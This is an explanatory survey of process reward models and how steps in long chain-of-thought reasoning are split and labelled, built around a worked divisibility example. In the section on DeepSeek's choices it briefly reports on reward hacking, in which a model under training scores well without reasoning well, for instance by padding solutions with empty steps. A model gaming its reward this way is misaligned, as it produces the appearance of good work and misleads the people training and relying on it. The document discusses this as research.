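# Step correctness in long chain-of-thought reasoning with backtracking

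## Grading reasoning one step at a time

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a large language model writes before it answers. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that models do markedly better on arithmetic and symbolic problems when a prompt gets them to write this reasoning first, and developers now put much of their effort into training models to reason this way. One way to train them is process supervision, in which a grader marks each step of the reasoning instead of looking only at the answer.

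That is easy enough when a solution runs straight from premises to conclusion. Current reasoning models often write something untidier. They try an approach, run into trouble, go back and try another. Suppose someone asks a model how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or 10, and the model writes:

1. There are 16 multiples of 6.
2. There are 10 multiples of 10.
3. Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 60, so there is 1.
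4. 16 + 10 − 1 = 25.
5. Wait, 30 is divisible by both, so the least common multiple is 30.
6. There are 3 multiples of 30.
7. 16 + 10 − 3 = 23.

The answer, 23, is right. Step 3 is false, since 30 and 90 are divisible by both numbers and neither is a multiple of 60. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct but starts from a false premise. The seven lines make up the trace, meaning all the reasoning written before the final answer. Step 5 is an example of reflection, text in which the model checks what it has already written. It also begins the backtracking, in which the model drops the reasoning that led to 25 and resumes from the two counts it made at the start. Step 3 is therefore a recovered mistake, a wrong step that the model corrects later in the same trace.

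*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short and long chains of thought by what each permits. A short chain has few statements, each leads only to the next, and none comes up twice. A long chain can have far more statements, branch into alternatives, and return to an earlier point to check or replace it. By this definition the divisibility trace is a long chain, even though it contains little text. Real long chains are much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a solution to a grade-school problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

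### Outcome rewards and process reward models

Long traces of this sort became widely known through R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone. In this method, the model writes many solutions, a reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. One reward was for correct results, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over training, accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer and included more checking. In one trace, an intermediate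 version of the model squares both sides of an equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. It doesn't show which parts of the trace led to that answer, so the algorithm needs a rule for distributing the reward across the trace. R1-Zero's algorithm samples a group of solutions to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the solution. Suppose the model samples four solutions to the divisibility problem and two of them end in the right answer, 23. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and every token gets +1 in a right solution and −1 in a wrong one. The false claim about 60 in step 3 then gets the same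 +1 as its correction in step 5. If the model had stopped at 25, its two true opening steps would have gotten the same −1 as the error. Zhang calls this uniform credit a "crude approximation", though one that works for shorter solutions.

A second weakness is that an outcome reward gives full credit to a right answer even when the model reached it through flawed logic or lucky errors, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out. An outcome reward also doesn't work for tasks such as proving a theorem, where there may be no final number to check.

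A process reward model (PRM) reads the problem and the steps so far, then gives the latest step a score, usually between 0 and 1. It is trained on traces in which each step is labeled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. If the PRM gives step *i* a score *r* and the label is *y*, the usual training loss for that step is −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)], which is small when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong extreme. The labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). They can also be computed. For Monte Carlo labels, a model finishes the solution several times from the step in question, and a program counts the right answers.

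Those two sources can disagree because they measure different things. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the traditional step label records whether the step is correct, which does not settle whether the model is on the right path. Three terms from reinforcement learning make the distinction exact. A policy is the rule for choosing what to write next, which for a language model is the model itself. The value of a prefix (the problem plus all steps so far) is the probability that a given model reaches the right answer from there. The advantage of a step is how much it raises or lowers that probability compared with what the model would do on average.

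Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general definitions, which use expected future reward instead of probability. Expected reward equals the probability of a right answer when the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discount for delay. Suppose the model goes on to reach 23 in 80 of 100 attempts after step 2, but in only 50 of 100 after step 3. Step 3 lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.5, so its advantage is −0.3. If the value is still 0.5 after step 4 and rises to 0.95 after step 5, the advantage of step 5, which begins with "Wait", is +0.45. These figures depend on the model. A stronger model might recover from step 3 nearly every time, in which case the same false sentence would have an advantage close to zero.

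Backtracking makes values changeable and hard to estimate. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek observes that a model writing a long trace may later revise or contradict its early text, which makes the final reward harder to predict from a partial response. DeepSeek gives this as one of its reasons for choosing an algorithm without a learned value model.

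### Choosing among solutions, and rewarding steps

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of step scores into two groups. Methods in one group leave the reasoning model unchanged and use extra computation when it answers a question. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the model writes N solutions and the PRM picks one. In more elaborate versions, the PRM prunes unpromising branches while the model is still writing.

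Lightman and colleagues tested best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition questions. They sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed model and compared different ways of choosing one. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. A model trained only on whether final answers were right did slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM beat both by a margin that widened as N grew. The two trained graders had learned from different data, which made the comparison harder to interpret, so the researchers repeated it at a smaller scale on identical solutions, with their large PRM replacing the human labellers. Step labels again produced the better grader. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of supervision on easier, grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train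 the solution-writing model against the step scores, so their result supports using PRMs to select solutions but leaves open their use in reinforcement learning.

To rank whole solutions with a PRM, the user must combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the method can decide the ranking when a trace contains a mistake it later recovers from. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent probabilities. Lambert's textbook also lists the mean and the minimum as options. Suppose a PRM gives step 3 of the divisibility trace 0.05 and the other six steps 0.95 each, while a rival solution reaches 25 in three steps that score 0.8 each. The mean ranks the divisibility trace higher (0.82 against 0.80), but the product (0.04 against 0.51) and the minimum (0.05 against 0.80) rank the rival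 higher.

| Way of combining | Trace that ends in 23 | Rival that ends in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The product and the minimum both select the wrong answer, even though the PRM judged step 3 correctly and scored the correction highly. They fail because they let one bad step ruin a solution's score even when a later step corrects it. This makes sense for a finished proof, but much less for a record of someone working the problem out.

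The other use of step scores is in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the group-based algorithm that R1 later used, also describes a version with step rewards. A PRM scores every step of every solution in the group, the algorithm normalizes the scores by the group's mean and standard deviation, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. Suppose three quarters of the steps in a group score 1 and the rest score 0. A score of 1 normalizes to about +0.58, and a score of 0 to about −1.73. If the PRM rejects only step 3 of the divisibility trace, the tokens of step 3 receive −1.73 plus 0.58 for each of the four steps after it, or about +0.58 in total. If the trace had ended at step 4, the same tokens would have received −1.15.

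So this formula does allow a solution to score well after the model repairs a mistake, but for the wrong reason. The sum counts every approved step, whether or not it helps, so three true but empty sentences after step 4 would have raised the total as much as the correction did.

In DeepSeek's 2024 experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training with step rewards beat training with outcome rewards on two benchmarks. But both kinds of reward came from trained reward models, so the experiments did not compare step rewards with the direct answer checking used to train R1. The main reinforcement learning run also capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit started at 32,768 and later doubled.

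### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving step scores out of R1

A year after that favourable result, DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning without a PRM. It gives three reasons under "Unsuccessful Attempts" in the supplement to the R1 paper. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may not be good enough and labelling by people does not scale. Third, DeepSeek holds that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model under training finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the training procedure.

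Padding a solution with empty steps would be one such hack, and Zheng and colleagues consider PRMs especially prone to it. Their evidence is thin, because it comes from the spread of step lengths in PRM800K rather than from a training run in which a model learned to pad. The worry about hacking also applies beyond step grading. The main R1 paper gives the same reason for avoiding all learned reward models on reasoning tasks, including those that judge only outcomes. Only the first two objections are specific to step grading.

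DeepSeek also cautions that the approaches it tried without success could still produce effective reasoning models. It grants that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best responses and at guiding search, but reports that in its own large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefit was small compared with the added computation. DeepSeek gives no measurements in this passage and does not specify which kind of PRM it tried.

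Some later developers have made the same choice where answers are easy to check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt for the language model Mellum 2 had an unambiguous programmatic check, so its developers did not need a separate reward model, whose noise might have drowned out the training signal. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes both human and Monte Carlo step labelling as infeasible at scale for agents, which are models that act over many turns in software or on the web. DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in 2025, but it graded whole proofs rather than individual steps. The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained reads an entire proof, lists the faults it finds and assigns a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model they trained using this verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

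Researchers are still interested in assigning finer-grained credit. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for dividing credit for an outcome among the parts of a reasoning trace or an agent's run. Of the 42 that two researchers coded in full, 32 responded to the lack of a direct way to check whether an intermediate step is right.

Much of the disagreement about PRMs concerns three questions that already arise in the seven lines above. The first is what counts as a step. Steps 5 to 7 could as easily be one unit as three, and a grader who merged steps 3 to 5 would have a single step containing both an error and its repair. The second is what makes a step correct. Step 4 is valid arithmetic that yields a wrong total, and step 3 is a false statement in a solution that reaches the right answer. The third is how penalizing mistakes affects the model that made them.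 It might learn to find the least common multiple properly the first time, or it might learn to stop writing "Wait".

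## Where one step ends and the next begins

The divisibility trace has numbered lines, but models don't usually number theirs, so a person or a program has to decide where to cut the text before anyone can label or reward a step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that takes a trace and returns a list of segments, each with its own reward. Under this definition, two PRMs that judge mathematics equally well but cut traces differently are different reward models. An outcome reward model is the extreme case, with the whole trace as one segment.

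In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods used to split reasoning into steps and found no consensus on what a step is. They chose to split at double line breaks because that seemed to be the most common method.

### Punctuation, line breaks and marker words

The simplest methods apply a fixed rule to the text. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at every line break and at every period followed by a space. *PDCR* (2026) describes such rules as more common than the alternatives because they take little computation and work with any model. The rules assume that each sentence makes one move in the reasoning, which is often untrue of mathematical writing. Belkhiter and colleagues object that a step in a hard problem can take several sentences. A single sentence can also make two moves. For example, "Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 60, so there is 1" contains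 a false claim and a count that follows from it. If the model numbers its lines, splitting after each period also produces steps that contain only a numeral, such as "3."

Splitting at double line breaks gives larger units, roughly paragraphs. PRM800K separates its steps with line breaks, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) takes the dataset's human labels as a sign that paragraph breaks often fall between subgoals. The paper also acknowledges that direct tests of step boundaries are scarce. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical failure in a solution from a small Qwen model. The model puts blank lines around its equations, so "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" becomes a step with nothing for a grader to check, and the equation it introduces becomes the next step.

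Long traces also contain a large number of units. Belkhiter and colleagues split traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 at double line breaks and got about 95 steps per problem on MATH and 469 on AIME. The steps averaged about 30 tokens.

A third kind of rule splits a trace at words that tend to accompany a change of direction. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) start a new segment wherever the model writes a marker such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm". They then had the model finish the solution from the end of each segment and took the most frequent answer, which raised accuracy over the original final answer by up to 13 points on the 2024 AIME and 10 on the 2025 AIME. For that purpose, the boundaries only have to be useful places to restart and don't have to separate true statements from false ones. In the divisibility trace, the only marker is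 the "Wait" in line 5, so lines 1 to 4 become one segment containing two correct counts, the false claim about 60 and the wrong total.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, use a more elaborate version of the marker rule. Their aim is to shorten traces by giving redundant steps less credit, so they want text that begins with "Wait" to stand apart from what comes before it. They list three kinds of phrase:

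- confusion phrases, such as "Wait", "But" and "Let me double-check";
- progression phrases, such as "First," and "Now";
- summary phrases, such as "So" and "Therefore".

A confusion phrase starts a new step wherever it occurs. The other two kinds start one only after a double line break. The program then goes through the steps from left to right and merges any that fall below a minimum length:

1. A short step that opens with a confusion phrase joins the step after it.
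2. A short step that opens with a summary phrase joins the step before it.
3. A short step that opens with a progression phrase joins the step after it, unless that next step opens with a confusion phrase. In that case it joins the step before it.

After each merge, the program checks whether the combined step is still too short. On the divisibility trace, these rules give the same two units as the simpler marker method (lines 1 to 4 and lines 5 to 7), and no minimum length would join them. The procedure depends heavily on its word lists. "But" often introduces an ordinary premise, which the program would isolate as if it expressed doubt. If a model wrote "30 is divisible by both, so 60 was wrong", it would be correcting itself without using any listed phrase, and the program would not mark a boundary.

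*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the reasoning after a roughly fixed number of tokens, regardless of meaning, and uses longer steps if there would otherwise be too many. A step earns a reward only if it raises the model's confidence in the answer above the highest level reached by any earlier step. A boundary can fall mid-sentence, which would be a serious fault if someone had to judge whether the step was true, but it matters less when the only question is whether the text was worth its length.

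### Points of high uncertainty

*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) argues that particular words don't usually mark the decision points in a text. It divides the text into steps where the model has low confidence in its next word, on the assumption that the reasoning could have gone another way there.

Other methods of this kind use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), the entropy is −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over all tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gives one token 98% and another 2% has an entropy of about 0.10, and a model split evenly between two tokens has 0.69. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) cuts at high-entropy tokens but ignores opening brackets and similar symbols. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at a set number of the highest entropy peaks, with a minimum distance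 between them. It uses entropy instead of marker words because models not trained to write the markers don't produce them at every stage.

The minimum distance between cuts is a sensible precaution, because when *Believe Your Model* (2026) cut at every token with entropy above 0.672, the steps were far too short. Belkhiter and colleagues note that confidence-based cuts often split a step between equations, and that the method needs the model's token probabilities, which aren't in the text.

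Suppose the model gives "30" and "60" similar probabilities while writing line 3. A cut at that point ends one step with "Numbers divisible by both are multiples of" and starts the next with "60, so there is 1". The first fragment makes no claim, so it can't be true or false. But this is an excellent place to measure value, because the model's chance of reaching 23 drops as soon as it writes "60". Cutting where the model is uncertain can therefore work well for Monte Carlo labels but be nearly useless to a person looking for false statements.

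Liu and colleagues report that their PRM gave the best best-of-N results at the time and cost over 30% less to build than existing open-source PRMs. But those PRMs differ from theirs in more than where steps begin and end, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step boundaries.

### Boundaries that a model writes

A language model can also place the boundaries based on content. One option is to give a finished trace to a second model and ask it to insert them. This assumes that the second model understands the reasoning well enough to divide it and won't change the text. Xiong and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to segment each solution eight times, and kept only the versions that reproduced the original exactly and followed the required format.

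Another option is to prompt the reasoning model to mark its own steps as it writes. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) does this by telling the model to put each step inside numbered tags. Belkhiter and colleagues consider such prompting unreliable because it adds tokens and the model can make mistakes in a task it never trained for. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, also found that publicly available reasoning models follow such instructions poorly.

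Xiong and colleagues therefore trained the model to do it. They gave the Llama model three criteria for a good step:

- **Unified purpose.** The step serves one clear objective, such as setting up an equation, doing a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
- **Logical cohesion.** Its lines form an uninterrupted flow, and a new step begins when the focus shifts.
- **Clear transition.** A new step begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when the model goes from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

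They sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, kept up to four correct ones per problem, and fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the versions Llama had segmented. The average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 when split at double line breaks to 6.0 for the smaller model, and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one. Learning to mark steps did not visibly harm accuracy on 500 MATH problems, which went from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and stayed at 73.3% for the larger one.

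Xiong and colleagues then trained StepWiser, a judge that writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. They labeled the steps by finishing each solution 16 times from every boundary, so fewer steps also meant less computation. The judge received a reward of 1 during reinforcement learning whenever its verdict matched the label. They tested it on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with right final answers and its accuracy on those with wrong answers. The best 7-billion-parameter StepWiser scored 61.9, against 39.7 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of labels.

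The judge also helped while the model was writing. Whenever the judge rejected a step, the model deleted that step and tried again, up to five times. This raised average accuracy on two sets of problems from 57.4% to 63.3% for the larger model and from 31.2% to 36.9% for the smaller one. A model trained on solutions that the judge chose from among those with right answers averaged 63.0%, against 60.9% for one trained on solutions selected by final answer alone.

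These gains come from the whole method, including the judge's written analysis and the reinforcement learning. All of the solutions came from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Xiong and colleagues expect their segmentation to help more with models that write long traces, which often exceed 150 steps when split at double line breaks, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

### One trace, different labels

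In the divisibility trace, the value was 0.8 after line 2, 0.5 after lines 3 and 4, and 0.95 after line 5. Suppose it was also 0.8 at the start, since the opening counts are easy, and reaches 1 once the model has written 23. The unit that contains the false claim about 60 then looks quite different under different cuts:

| Where the boundaries fall | Unit with the false claim | Contains a mistake? | Change in value |
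|---|---|---|---|
| After every line | Line 3 | Yes | −0.30 |
| Only before "Wait" | Lines 1 to 4 | Yes | −0.30 |
| Around lines 3 to 5 | Lines 3 to 5 | Yes | +0.15 |
| Nowhere | Lines 1 to 7 | Yes | +0.20 |

If line 3 is its own step, a grader looking for mistakes and a grader looking at value both mark it down. If lines 3 to 5 form one step, the first grader still marks it down because it contains a false statement, but the second marks it up because the repair outweighs the mistake and leaves the model better off than it was before the step.

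This could cause trouble in StepWiser's own training. The judge is prompted to decide whether a step contains any explicit mistake, but the labels come from success rates. Under one of the labelling rules, a step passes if the success rate after it divided by the rate before it exceeds a threshold, which was 0.8 for the smaller model. Line 3 alone has a ratio of 0.63 and fails, but lines 3 to 5 together have a ratio of 1.19 and pass. If those lines were treated as one step, a judge that correctly spotted the false claim would get no reward. The criteria for a good step reduce this danger, because the "Wait" in line 5 begins a new phase and should begin a new step.

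Where the boundaries fall also affects any score that averages over steps, because one mistake lowers the average less when the trace is divided into more steps. If a grader gives 0 to a step with a mistake and 1 to any other, and counts line 4 as correct arithmetic, the same trace averages 0.86 with a boundary after every line, 0.80 with lines 3 to 5 merged, and 0.50 with a single boundary before "Wait".

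### Experiments that vary the cut

To learn how much this matters in practice, researchers have to change the boundaries and hold the labelling method fixed. Xiong and colleagues did so with their smaller model. They trained judges on steps cut at double line breaks and on steps the model had marked itself, under two labelling rules. One rule was the ratio just described. The other approved a step if at least one of the 16 completions reached the right answer. The scores are for ProcessBench:

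| Labelling rule | How the judge was trained | Double line breaks | Self-marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any completion right | Classifier | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Any completion right | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Ratio of success rates | Classifier | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Ratio of success rates | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

The self-marked steps made almost no difference to the classifiers' scores but raised those of the judges trained by reinforcement learning by 3.7 and 5.2 points, with 37% fewer steps to label. Xiong and colleagues suggest that better step boundaries remove uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. The results are good evidence that step boundaries can matter, but they come from one small model with a single score per condition. The two sets of solutions probably also came from different versions of the model,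 before and after it learned to mark its steps, so the text may have differed as well as the boundaries.

*Believe Your Model* compared several ways of dividing reasoning into steps, using a method that checks the model's confidence at every boundary and can trigger reflection while the model is still writing. It tested boundaries at single line breaks, double line breaks, high-entropy tokens and fixed windows of 256 to 2,048 tokens. Double line breaks worked best. The results differed mainly because of how often each type of boundary triggered reflection, so in this method the choice of boundary affects what the model writes as well as how its reasoning is divided.

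Gwak and colleagues tested whether their finding about reasoning traces depended on how the traces were split into steps. They had originally split traces at double line breaks and measured the average entropy of each step. A solution was more likely to be correct if entropy had few sudden jumps between neighboring steps and varied widely over the whole trace. They repeated the comparison with traces split into windows of 2,048 tokens and with traces split at marker words such as "But" and "Wait", using three models on three sets of 30 competition problems. They concluded that the pattern was robust, but their results only partly support this.

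With steps defined by fixed windows, high-variation traces were more accurate than low-variation ones in eight of the nine comparisons. With steps defined by marker words, they were more accurate in only four, tied in two, and less accurate in three. The measure of sudden jumps showed the expected pattern in seven of the nine comparisons with marker words, but with fixed windows, the traces with the fewest and the most jumps had identical accuracy in all nine.

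Those ties probably occur because short traces always score zero. A jump counted only if it was more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. Among *n* numbers, none can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a trace needs at least 11 changes, and therefore 12 windows, before any jump can count. That takes more than 22,500 tokens.

Dividing the reasoning into steps more accurately can't fix a reward that is wrong for other reasons. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried marking steps by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and scored them in several ways, on three sizes of model and two datasets. None of the attempts produced a useful training signal. Even the plausible step rewards were specific to one task, such as linear algebra.

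### Choosing a cut for a purpose

How best to split a reasoning chain into steps depends on what the steps will be used for. *InfoDensity* (2026), for example, splits at double line breaks to analyze mistakes but uses a different unit for reinforcement learning.

A step used for finding errors has to be long enough to make a complete claim and short enough to end before the model corrects itself. Zheng and colleagues report that PRMs penalize valid partial steps because a boundary fell at an awkward place in the syntax. They would like models to learn their own boundary tokens. They also suggest that steps might be unnecessary if a critic continuously monitored the model's internal activations and intervened when the reasoning went wrong. Of the methods already in use, StepWiser's criteria are the best suited to finding errors, because they require each step to have a self-contained purpose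 and a new step to start when checking begins.

Rewards based on value are, in principle, less sensitive to where steps are divided, because changes in value add up. The changes over lines 3, 4 and 5 are −0.30, 0 and +0.45, which sum to the +0.15 of the merged unit. Smaller steps therefore lose no information, and they show where the value fell and recovered. In practice, noise limits how small the steps can be. With 16 completions, an estimated success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125, so the effect of a single 30-token step will often be too small to detect.

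When the goal is to save computation, short, frequent steps are useful because each boundary is another chance to stop the model. Belkhiter and colleagues classify each step as the model writes it, and stop the model when it seems to have moved from building an answer to checking one. Their method cut token use by 20% to 50% at similar accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Sarwar and colleagues save memory instead. They cut traces at markers such as "Wait" and "Hmm", have a larger model summarize each segment in a sentence or two, and train a reasoning model to write in this format. The model can then delete each segment once it has written the summary. This freed an average of 85% of the memory the trace took up, with an 8.67% drop in performance on mathematical tasks. They call their boundaries rough, and a rough boundary can lead the model to delete work it still needs. If it summarizes lines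 1 to 4 of the divisibility trace as "There are 25 such integers", it keeps the wrong total and loses the counts of 16 and 10 that it needs to correct it.

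## Correct as free of error: labels up to the first mistake

The oldest way to decide which steps are correct is to read each one and look for a mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators did this with model-written solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step has a major mistake if it states something incorrect, or if the solution can no longer reach the right answer "without undoing that step". Steps before the marked one count as correct, and the marked step and all later steps count as incorrect.

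The condition about undoing covers steps that contain no false statement. Suppose someone solving the divisibility problem writes, "I'll add the number of multiples of 6 to the number of multiples of 10 and give that as the answer." They haven't said anything false about numbers, but the plan leads to 26, and they can reach 23 only by dropping it. The wording therefore allows for solutions that undo a step, but undoing one doesn't change any labels. In the seven-line trace, step 5 undoes step 3, and steps 5 to 7 still count as incorrect because each label records whether all the steps so far are correct.

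Uesato and colleagues used 9,856 of these labels to train a PRM and compared it with a reward model trained only on final answers. Each model selected one of 96 solutions per problem, all generated by the same fine-tuned model. The PRM's selections had wrong final answers on 14.1% of problems, against 14.8% for the other reward model. Among selections with right answers, 3.5% of the PRM's and 4.4% of the other model's contained at least one incorrect step, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators.

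One reason for the small gap is that the model trained on final answers had largely learned to find mistakes. Its step scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. That is plausible for short solutions without backtracking, where a wrong step usually means a wrong answer. The researchers caution that the result may be specific to their dataset.

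One group of researchers looked for reasoning errors only in solutions with right answers. Wrong answers are easy to catch, but a student who is given a right answer with a bad explanation has no sign that anything is wrong. By this measure, a mistake that the model later repairs still counts as an error.

### PRM800K's three labels

In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues used three labels instead of two. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

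Their summary of the labelling instructions defines the labels differently. A neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and every other step is negative. Even this early definition of a good step required more than correctness, since a correct calculation that is too long to check easily would be negative.

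The neutral label let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps, and the choice made little difference to their best-of-N results. They got their 78.2% result by multiplying step scores and counting neutral steps as positive. Counting them as negative gave 77.4%. Using the minimum step score instead gave 77.6% with neutral steps as positive and 77.8% with them as negative.

About 5% of the labels came from an initial phase, in which people compared alternative next steps and wrote their own if all the alternatives were negative. The solution then continued from an acceptable step. Many of these solutions contained long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. In the main phase, people read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

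Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first mistake to simplify the comparison with final-answer supervision. Both kinds of supervision then show that a bad solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its location. Stopping there also keeps the cost of labelling similar for both. They argue that, without an answer that is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake.

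That equivalence doesn't hold for the divisibility trace, where the mistake in step 3 doesn't determine whether 23 is right. The difference would rarely have come up in PRM800K, because the researchers deliberately showed labelers convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Only about 14% of the labeled solutions ended correctly, so few could have contained a mistake, a repair and a right answer.

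### ProcessBench and the search for the first mistake

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, turned this kind of labelling into a test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from grade school to mathematical olympiads. For each solution, the model under test must give the position of the earliest error or report that there is none. The annotators looked for four kinds of error, though they could also use their own judgment:

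- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, such as misapplying a concept;
- completeness errors, such as omitting a condition or justification that the solution needs to be valid.

The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on error-free solutions. A model that approves every solution therefore scores 0, and one that finds a fifth of the errors and raises no false alarms scores 0.33.

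Finding the first error is hard even for experts. Zheng and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level mathematics read each solution, and added up to two more if the three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, mostly because no three people agreed. Among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of their four sources, the first three readers agreed on 80.1% of the error-free solutions but only 47.8% of those with an error.

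ProcessBench asks only for the earliest error because the correctness of later steps can be "ambiguous or debatable". If a solution calculates *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, the next steps may follow the rules of algebra and still give wrong results. Step 4 of the divisibility trace has this problem. A model that answered "step 3" would get full credit on ProcessBench regardless of how it judged steps 4 to 7.

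A Qwen model fine-tuned on PRM800K did better on this test than the open-source PRMs of the time, several of which used Monte Carlo labels. This is unsurprising, because PRM800K and ProcessBench define a correct step in nearly the same way. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the test, treating the first prefix that scores below 0.5 as the location of the error.

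The annotators also found errors in solutions with right answers: 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues see this as a weakness of rewarding final answers alone. Many of these errors probably went uncorrected, because the solutions average only five to nine steps. For long chains of thought, the same percentages would be much weaker evidence of this problem, because the position of the first error doesn't show whether the model fixed its mistake or reached the right answer by luck.

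### Why the label belongs to the prefix

Jia, Fang and colleagues formalize this idea in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026). They call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, but they label prefixes instead of individual steps. The label *y*(*t*) is 1 if the problem and steps 1 to *t* contain an error, and 0 otherwise. Adding text can't remove an error from text already written, so *y*(*t* + 1) ≥ *y*(*t*). The label for the whole solution is the largest of its prefix labels, which is why the paper compares a solution to a chain with a weakest link.

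The question "Do the first four steps contain an error?" has only one answer, so it avoids the ambiguity of "Is step 4 correct?", which has two defensible answers, one about the arithmetic and one about the total. It is also useful if the solution never backtracks, because the error then remains part of the argument and the conclusion rests on it.

Once a trace backtracks, the label is still well defined but no longer indicates whether the argument is sound. After step 5, the divisibility trace contains a false statement that the model has stopped using. Steps 6 and 7 depend on steps 1, 2 and 5, which are all true. Jia and colleagues restrict their definition to reasoning without self-correction, and only sketch a version that would first remove retracted claims.

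Applied to the divisibility trace, the four approaches give these labels:

| Source | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Steps 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues | Positive | Negative | No label |
| ProcessBench | Before the error | First error | No label |
| Jia and colleagues | No error so far | Contains an error | Contains an error |

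The choice between "incorrect" and "no label" affects what a PRM learns. If steps 4 to 7 have no labels, the PRM gets no training on corrections, and its score for "Wait, 30 is divisible by both" depends on how it generalizes from other text. If those steps are labeled incorrect, the PRM learns to give the correction a low score.

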